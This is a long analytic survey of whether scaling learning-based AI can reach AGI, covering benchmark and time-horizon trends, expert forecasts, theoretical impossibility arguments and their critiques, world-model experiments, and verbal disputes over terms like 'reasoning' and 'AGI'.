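The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had since corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. The corrections alone can hardly account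 for such a large increase. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems. The increase is still evidence for Chen and colleagues' expert tier, but it is almost no evidence about breadth.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

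The latest value, for Claude Mythos Preview, is given only as "at least 16 hours". To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and its current set has too few this long. It therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An upward trend beyond 16 hours could be real or could come from a handful of tasks.

Forecasts based on these horizons depend heavily on the chosen trend. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series, which would put a month-long horizon in early 2027 or early 2028. Such horizons are relevant to OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomous work, and to the "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic's Ben Mann, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*.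 An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay. But the horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which would get most employees fired, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Fletcher and Khan call such tasks closed worlds and think that AGI requires coping with open ones, where goals conflict and rules change.

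By contrast, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks stayed flat in 2026 while benchmark scores rose sharply. If so, models may be improving fastest where developers can check answers automatically, as Sutskever and Kambhampati would expect. Naam's evidence is most relevant to Bennett's artificial scientist, though flat results on one company's tasks can't show whether models have stopped improving at research elsewhere.

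His reading also conflicts with that of Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The Epoch index shows no such speedup. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, compared with a trend of 14 or 15. Amodei can see unreleased models that the index doesn't cover, so he may be right, but outsiders can't yet confirm it.

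### Forecasts and outcomes

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concluded that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Sutton compares methods but does not claim that any of them will reach AGI.

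R&D World reports that Sutton later praised Marcus as the first to make the case for "the limitations of LLMs", and calls this a public reversal, though it may not be. Language models use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, so Sutton can expect systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them for the reasons in his essay. He and Marcus agree that language models are not enough, but Marcus wants to add the hand-built symbolic structure that the essay warned against. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 fits Sutton's expectation better than Marcus's, although today's systems still start from human text.

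Amodei's forecasts about programming are specific enough to check. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel in February 2026 that this had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, which is compatible with his figure but doesn't confirm it. So he was roughly right about his own company, but the forecast came true more slowly elsewhere, if at all. He calls the share of lines a very weak criterion, and still expects AI to do programming from start to finish by 2027 or 2028. In mid-2026 he wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably produce what he calls powerful AI. By November, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI surpasses people "in domain after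 domain", and asking for limits on the speed of development.

Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and it did disappoint many users. He was also right in February 2025 that scaling had not produced AGI. But anyone who concluded from this that progress was about to stop was wrong, since the Epoch index has risen faster since the end of 2024 than before. Marcus can reply that the gains came from reinforcement learning, tools and checkers rather than pure scaling. That is fair about 2025, but unless he says in advance how well a model without tools can do, most evidence can't count against his view. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (March 2026), Belle and Marcus rejected the claim that "scaling is all you need" and called hybrids the most promising path. Marcus is more cautious in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he praises a hybrid that used nearly a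 hundredth of the energy but notes that its builders designed it for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the agents of the time lacked too many abilities, including continual learning. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but their underlying models still don't learn continually by updating their weights.

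Demis Hassabis holds a position between Amodei's and Karpathy's. In December 2025 he said developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he thought one or two further breakthroughs would probably be necessary. By April 2026 he was saying language models alone would not be enough. The gains of 2026 fit this view, but they also fit nearly any view that expects scaling to help. His view would become testable if he said which tasks AI will be unable to do without those breakthroughs.

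Two days after The Decoder's article about the interview, Sutskever clarified his forecast. He wrote that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The improvements have come, but he has not said publicly what is missing, so nobody can check that part of the forecast. In July 2026 his company, Safe Superintelligence, made a deal with Nvidia that should increase its training capacity tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company now has research that deserves to be scaled.

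## Arguments that learning from data cannot reach AGI

Better training methods or more computation might remove most of the obstacles to scaling, but some critics argue that systems that learn in certain ways cannot reach AGI even in principle. If one of these critics is right, rising benchmark scores do not bring AGI closer.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists five senses in which a task can be out of reach. It may be a task that no computer can do, that would take a computer astronomically long, that a system can't learn from a feasible amount of data, that a language model lacks the capacity to represent, or that isn't computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many arguments against language models are about what the models can learn, even when they sound like claims about what a network can represent. What a system can learn depends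 on the data it gets and on what it starts with.

### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her examples of human behaviour contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, and she has to find it.

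Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and comes from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia can take samples from D and has a limit K on the length of her program. With probability at least δ(n), she has to find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

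where n is the length of the situations in bits. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, guessing works 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, one extra success in a million is enough.

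A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The Ingenia Theorem states that no tractable method solves this problem. Like most results of its kind, it relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples (x, y), where y is a single bit. It is promised that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is intractable.

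Suppose that a fast learning method M could solve Ingenia's problem. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly too:

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

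If a perfect program exists, M will very probably produce one that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. A fast M would therefore contradict Hirahara's result, so no fast M exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely and that today's systems are at best "decoys". They add that developers can't avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

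### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

Applied to AGI, the argument is:

1. To build a human-like system by learning from data, developers have to solve Ingenia's problem.
2. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. No fast method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. So no fast method can build a human-like system by learning from data.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D means different things in the first two premises. Developers need a method that works when D is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works for any distribution a computer can sample from quickly, because it runs M on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on that data. If D must be human behaviour, nobody has proved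 the second premise, and if D can be almost anything, the first premise is false. In Guerzhoy's view, the proof establishes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

He illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that no system can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to decide whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

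His other comparison is with SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list, but lists are easy if each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure, since chess players follow the rules and people rarely type random strings, but the proof uses none of it.

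A defender could try to show that some human behaviour is hard to learn. With pen and paper, people can in principle carry out any algorithm, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that no one could learn to predict the output from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use paper, the learning problem may be easier if the data include their written steps. Without those steps, the problem can be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no system could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but no person could either.

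Van Rooij has suggested on X that D is subject to an important restriction, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have published a full reply.

Children are another reason to doubt that human behaviour is a hard case. A child learns from examples to behave like the people around her, and the theorem covers every learning method, including one with a child's inborn tendencies. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took billions of years to produce those tendencies. That may be true, but it concerns how hard it is to design a good learner, which the theorem doesn't address.

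Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard, at least for text. A random choice among tens of thousands of tokens is right less than once in 10,000 tries, while Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that a method may work in simple situations and still need astronomical resources as n grows. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be before that happens, so it can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

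If the argument worked, it would rule out every method that learns human-like behaviour from samples, not only language models. But it wouldn't apply to a system that became good at human work by trial and error without behaving like a person. The argument would therefore rule out AGI only if AGI were defined as human-like behaviour, whereas OpenAI's charter requires only that AGI do work better than people.

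Their objection to treating AI systems as models of the mind doesn't depend on the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, similarly criticises the field's history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds. Even a machine that behaved exactly like a person might not explain how people think.

### A limit on trusted systems

Some impossibility proofs apply to all AI systems, whether or not they learn. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that judges whether programs always stop and may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and people trust it if they assume it is accurate.

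In the simplest version, they write a program G that queries A about G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. An accurate A can't answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever. So G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never give the right answer.

The result depends on a strict definition of human-level reasoning, under which a system must be able to solve every problem that a person can provably solve. Chen and colleagues' definition requires a system to do almost all cognitive tasks, so a failure on G would hardly matter under it. The proof also applies to a program with hand-written rules, so it gives no reason to expect other methods to do better than learning. One could even write a similar program about a mathematician whom everyone trusts.

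### Accumulating errors

In talks since 2023, LeCun has given a much simpler argument against language models:

1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. These errors are independent, and the model can't undo them.
3. So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.
4. This probability falls exponentially with n, so long answers will almost always be wrong.

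With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.00004. The same formula applies to moves in the Tower of Hanoi. It follows from the premises, but both parts of the second premise are doubtful.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, LeCun himself called the independence of errors a very strong assumption. If errors aren't independent, the average error rate doesn't determine how often a text is correct. Suppose a model gets 20% of the tokens wrong in one text out of 20 and none wrong in the other 19. Its average error rate is 1%, but 95% of its texts have no errors.

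Correction makes an even bigger difference. If a model immediately corrects nine errors in ten, e is in effect 0.001, and the chance of a correct answer of 1,000 tokens rises to about 0.37. At 10,000 tokens it is still only about 0.00005, because the formula treats each remaining error as permanent. But a model may also notice an old mistake much later. Let c be the probability, at each token, that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track. In a long text, the chance that it is on track at any given point approaches

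c / (c + e).

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this is 91%, no matter how long the text becomes. LeCun's formula is the special case where c = 0.

The value of c depends on the model and the task. Reasoning models often write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, so not every error is permanent. However, a model has to recognise a mistake to correct it, and GPT-4 could not reliably recognise its mistakes when Arkoudas questioned it.

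Training affects c as well. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can compound in a system that only imitates a teacher, because a single mistake may take it into situations the teacher never demonstrated. If the system errs in a share ε of the teacher's situations, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the number grew as εT. In 2011 they and Geoffrey Gordon showed that the growth can fall to roughly εT if the teacher also shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Reinforcement learning similarly trains a language model on its own attempts, so the model can learn to recover from its mistakes.

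The formula does not depend on how a system learned. It applies to anything that produces a long series of steps without being able to go back, including a person who dictates a proof without correcting herself. At most, it rules out one way of using text prediction. It matters mainly for definitions of AGI that require long stretches of reliable work, such as the charter's, which demands autonomy.

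### Observation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: which things occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. Data about one level may not answer questions about the next. Suppose half of all patients take a certain tablet, and there are two possible explanations of who recovers.

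| | The tablet works | The tablet does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes it | A random half | The healthier half |
| Recovery among those who take it | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among those who don't | 40% | 40% |
| Recovery if everyone had to take it | 80% | 60% |

Nobody can tell which explanation is true just from records of who took the tablet and who recovered, even records of a billion patients. Yet the two explanations imply different outcomes if a doctor gave the tablet to everyone.

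Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that this situation is the normal one. By their causal hierarchy theorem, if someone picks a causal system at random, in a precise mathematical sense, the probability is zero that observations alone settle all questions about interventions. An argument against learning from data could use the theorem like this:

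1. An AGI has to know what its actions would cause.
2. Observations alone do not in general determine the effects of actions.
3. A system that learns from data has only observations.
4. So a system that learns from data can't become an AGI.

The theorem supports the second premise, but only "in general", because people can work out some effects from observations if they make suitable assumptions about what causes what. Astronomers, for example, have learned what makes stars shine without being able to move them. The third premise is the weakest, for two reasons.

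One reply is that people describe interventions in text. A medical journal may report that doctors chose at random which patients got a tablet, and that 60% recovered both with and without it. A language model is only trained to predict the text of this report, but the text describes an experiment and shows that the tablet had no effect on recovery. Pearl accepted in a 2023 interview with Amstat News that language models can get around the barrier in this way, because the people who wrote the text already have causal models of the world.

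Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that models may only repeat causal facts they have read. If so, a model would know about the tablet but not about a new drug that nobody has tested. A person would also need an experiment to learn about the new drug, so the more important question is whether a model can learn how to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that it can, at least in simple settings. They trained systems only on records of other agents' experiments, and the systems could then run their own experiments to work out causal relations they had not met in training.

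The other reason is that a system can act during training. Reinforcement learning produces data about the results of the system's own actions, so it involves interventions as well as observations. For example, a system can try every key in an unfamiliar game to see what each one does.

The argument therefore rules out only learning purely from passive observation, without descriptions of experiments or helpful assumptions. It is most relevant to definitions of AGI that require discoveries, such as Bennett's artificial scientist, which would need access to a laboratory just as human scientists do.

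### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone can't teach a system what words mean. They asked readers to imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that when it eventually cuts the cable, it can answer one islander in the other's place.

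The octopus does well at small talk. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply that this is a great idea, as people do after such messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to communicate.
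2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that include only one side of it.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training data.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Their claim is plausible for "seven", which someone can understand by knowing how it relates to six, eight and fourteen, but less plausible for "red".

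The third premise is too strong, because people don't combine words at random. They tend to write things that are true, so the patterns in their text carry information about the world. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied how far this information helps a learner that can ask whether two expressions are interchangeable in assertions. The learner could work out which expressions have the same meaning in artificial languages where each expression means the same in every context. No algorithm could do so in general when meaning can depend on context, so the results support Bender and Koller only for languages of that kind.

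GPT-2 could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy points out that GPT-3 could do simple sums. He suggests that scaling may not have reached its limits yet, or that a system can learn something like a model of the world from observation alone. Bender and Koller's mistake doesn't refute their claim about meaning, which concerns understanding rather than correct answers, but it casts doubt on using that claim to predict what language models will be unable to do.

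The bear example has the same difficulty. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model is trained on hunting guides and survival manuals. The model could give useful advice about sticks, but Bender and Koller could still deny that it knew what a stick was. They and their critics may then agree about everything the model can do and disagree only about what counts as meaning.

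The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021, suggests a stronger claim about ability. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. The previous-word model in Lawrence and Maasch's appendix is an example. An n-gram model can't add arbitrarily long numbers because the digits it needs may be too far back. Language models built on transformers don't have this limit because they can read all the earlier tokens in their input.

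Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from text alone. They explicitly leave open whether a system could learn meaning from pictures with captions or from computer code with its expected results. Today's leading models take images as input and train on code that they run, so few of them learn from text alone. Even for text-only systems, the argument rules out AGI only if AGI is defined as requiring understanding, and most definitions in use require only results.

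### LeCun's world models

LeCun's main argument is that a human-level system needs a world model to plan, and that training on text doesn't produce an adequate one. A world model, in his sense, predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. Guerzhoy treats this as another claim about learnability. Large enough networks can in principle represent a world model, so the question is whether they can learn one from text.

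LeCun argues that text contains little information compared with what a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 megabytes per second, the child's eyes have taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. But people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are no less intelligent. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement, but then contact with the world would matter more than the amount of visual data.

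His alternative, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It does not try to predict every pixel of a video, because many details, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and irrelevant to most plans. An encoder turns the current image x into a list of numbers s(x) and the next image y into s(y). A predictor P then estimates s(y) from s(x) and an action a, and training lowers the error

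‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖².

An encoder could reduce this error to zero by producing the same numbers for every image, which would make the predictions useless. Training therefore needs an additional rule that keeps the numbers informative. To plan, the system searches for the series of actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal. It carries out the first action, observes the new situation and plans again from there, which keeps its prediction errors from accumulating.

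Meta tested the idea in V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up objects and moving them to the positions shown in a goal image. This is good evidence that such a model can support short-term planning, but V-JEPA 2 is far from human-level intelligence.

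In 2026 LeCun still described his approach as promising but unproven. In February, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued that a system must make strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly. They called learning from unlabelled data a promising source of general knowledge and world models a useful mechanism for planning. LeCun's forecast at Brown in April was similarly cautious. His proposal is a form of learning from data, so his argument cannot rule out reaching AGI that way.

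### What networks learn about their worlds

Researchers have tested whether networks that predict sequences form a model of what produces them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They reported that a second, small network could read the state of nearly every square from the transformer's internal activity. When they changed this activity to represent a flipped piece, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The transformer had evidently learned a usable model of the board.

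Later tests were less encouraging. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It almost always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers included many streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force is proportional to

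m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The forces it predicted fitted a meaningless formula instead, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned separate rules of thumb for separate cases.

This result may differ from the Othello result because the two training tasks required different knowledge. Predicting legal moves is hard without knowing where the pieces are, but a person can predict an orbit without knowing anything about forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. A single law would be more useful to a network trained on falling apples and tides as well as planets, though the network might simply learn more rules of thumb.

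The network in the planet experiment learned from positions in space, so the result is not evidence against learning from text in particular. It also raises a concern about LeCun's approach, because a system that predicts what it sees may likewise learn shortcuts that fail when the task changes. A text model has one advantage, which is that it can read a statement of Newton's law.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions. This supports LeCun's claim that planning needs a world model, but it also lets his critics infer a world model from an agent's success. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim that such systems can't predict the effects of their actions, at least in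 small worlds with fixed rules, but it is much weaker evidence about real-world settings such as kitchens and roads.

LeCun is thus arguing against learning mainly from text, and how much his argument matters depends on whether AGI has to act in the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out of their definition of AGI, so a system could meet it without being able to clear a table. LeCun and his co-authors prefer the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, which includes every important physical task.

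## How much of the disagreement is about words

LeCun and Hendrycks's group could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they mean different things by the term. Such a dispute ends once both sides see that they are using the same words differently. William James gave a famous example in 1907. A man walks around a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

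People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), therefore recommends a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the contested word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without them that the two sides still disagree about and that bears on the original dispute. Roughly, settling this sentence either way should also settle the original one.
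3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there is none, it is about the word.

If two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer stop using the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything else for them to disagree about.

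Chalmers offers the test as a rule of thumb. It can fail when a language has no other words for the subject, as may happen with basic moral terms such as "good". The result also applies only to the particular people in the dispute, because one pair may agree on all the facts that another pair disputes. In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2013) points out problems with existing accounts of what makes a dispute merely verbal, but many cases are clear without an exact account.

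### Banning "reason"

The dispute between Sébastien Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati is at least partly about facts. Bubeck says that the latest models reason, and Kambhampati thinks they do something closer to retrieval. If neither could use the words "reason", "think", "understand", "retrieval" or "pattern matching", they would still disagree about whether GPT-5.5, without tools, can carry out a procedure on inputs much larger than any it was trained on. Kambhampati expects it to fail roughly where the training examples end, and Bubeck doesn't.

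Højer's dispute with people who say that models reason may be mostly about words. He can accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by first identifying Texas, and still prefer to call this "inference". The two sides have nothing to test unless he expects models to fail where the others expect them to succeed. The question of whether a calculator reasons is even more clearly about words, since everyone agrees on what a calculator does.

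Chalmers also suggests replacing a contested word with several numbered ones. For example, reason₁ could mean answering a class of multi-step problems reliably, and reason₂ could mean applying the rules of the subject exactly. Few people would now deny that the leading models reason₁ about school arithmetic. Experiments are needed to determine whether they reason₂ about twenty-digit sums.

AAAI (2025) surveyed the AI research community and found little agreement on what "reasoning" means. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over 55% chose to answer the questions on reasoning, which included a list of properties a process might need to count as reasoning.

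| Required property | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Knowledge can be incorporated | 77.5% |
| Explanations can be provided | 72.5% |
| Several steps lead to the conclusion | 56.9% |
| It involves a search process | 44.7% |
| Guaranteed correctness | 37.4% |
| Use of a formal system and solver | 23.7% |

On a generous reading, language models easily meet the three most popular requirements. But "explanations can be provided" doesn't specify whether an explanation has to describe what the system did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers did not. The argument from exactness also has a problem, because it starts from a requirement close to guaranteed correctness, which most of these researchers did not select.

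### Banning "scaling" and "AGI"

Both "scaling" and "AGI" are contested terms in the claim that scaling will reach AGI. When Gary Marcus denies the claim, he uses "scaling" to mean larger pretraining runs, while Dario Amodei's hypothesis also covers reinforcement learning. If they avoided the word, they could agree that larger pretraining runs alone did not produce the gains of 2025 and 2026. They would still disagree about whether further progress needs hand-built symbolic structure.

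"Breakthrough" is ambiguous too. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI will probably need one or two more breakthroughs, but training models to write long chains of thought could count either as a breakthrough or as an extension of existing methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. In it, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% that they are enough.

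In the same poll, 22.3% of respondents, or about 23 people, said that AGI already exists, while 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. So at least three people seem to think that AGI exists but did not say that current methods are enough. Respondents evidently used the word in different ways, even though Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

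If they set aside the word "AGI", Chen and colleagues could agree with Hendrycks's group about which exams models can pass, and both could accept that a model's weights don't change after release. They might still disagree about how much fixed weights limit the work a model can do.

### Factual disagreements that remain

Researchers would still disagree about how reliably models solve unfamiliar problems even if they avoided disputed words such as "reasoning". Success on new mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence that models can solve some of these problems. Sceptics expect failures on problems that differ more from the training data. Both sides could test this by agreeing in advance on a set of problems and a measure of how much each differs from known ones, then predicting the scores.

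Researchers also disagree about lasting learning after deployment. Those who disagree about whether a model's notes count as learning could still accept the same test result. They could measure whether a model, with all its notes, does better work for a hospital's billing department after six months there than on its first day, then compare its improvement with a new employee's.

People also disagree about whether AI will take over whole jobs. The best-documented case is AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the leading companies are close to fully handing over the execution of this work to AI. It cites Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of the company's AI research work is at or above "AI collaborates", the fourth of six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the share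 of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which reached 26% in August 2026. So Anthropic can truthfully say that AI collaborates on nearly all of its research or that AI leads about a quarter of it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, so agents did 85% of the total. But the other 15% may include the decisions on which the rest depends, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A better test of whether AI can do the whole job would be how a project fares when its human researchers are away for a month.

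### What forecasters were forecasting

Forecasts for AGI and similar milestones differ by decades, partly because they are forecasts of different things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Different random groups answered different questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

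The other forecasts in the table come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, and from a standing panel of experts. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Respondents | Even chance by |
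|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 1,714 researchers | 2047 |
| The same | December 2024 | Part or all of a sample of 1,580 | 2042 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 774 researchers | 2116 |
| The same | December 2024 | Part or all of a sample of 1,580 | 2098 |
| "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
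| "First general AI system" | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Metaculus sets four conditions for each of its milestones. A weakly general system must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance test), and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

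The same website uses the same method for both questions, so most of the four-year difference probably reflects the harder conditions. Neither list requires a system to hold a job. Both require a single system to pass every test, so the dates also depend on whether anyone runs the tests. A company could have a suitable model for years without testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is far more demanding, since AI doesn't meet it if good professionals still outperform AI in even one mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone who gave exactly these answers would be giving AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate predictions,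 gave a similar median date of 2047.

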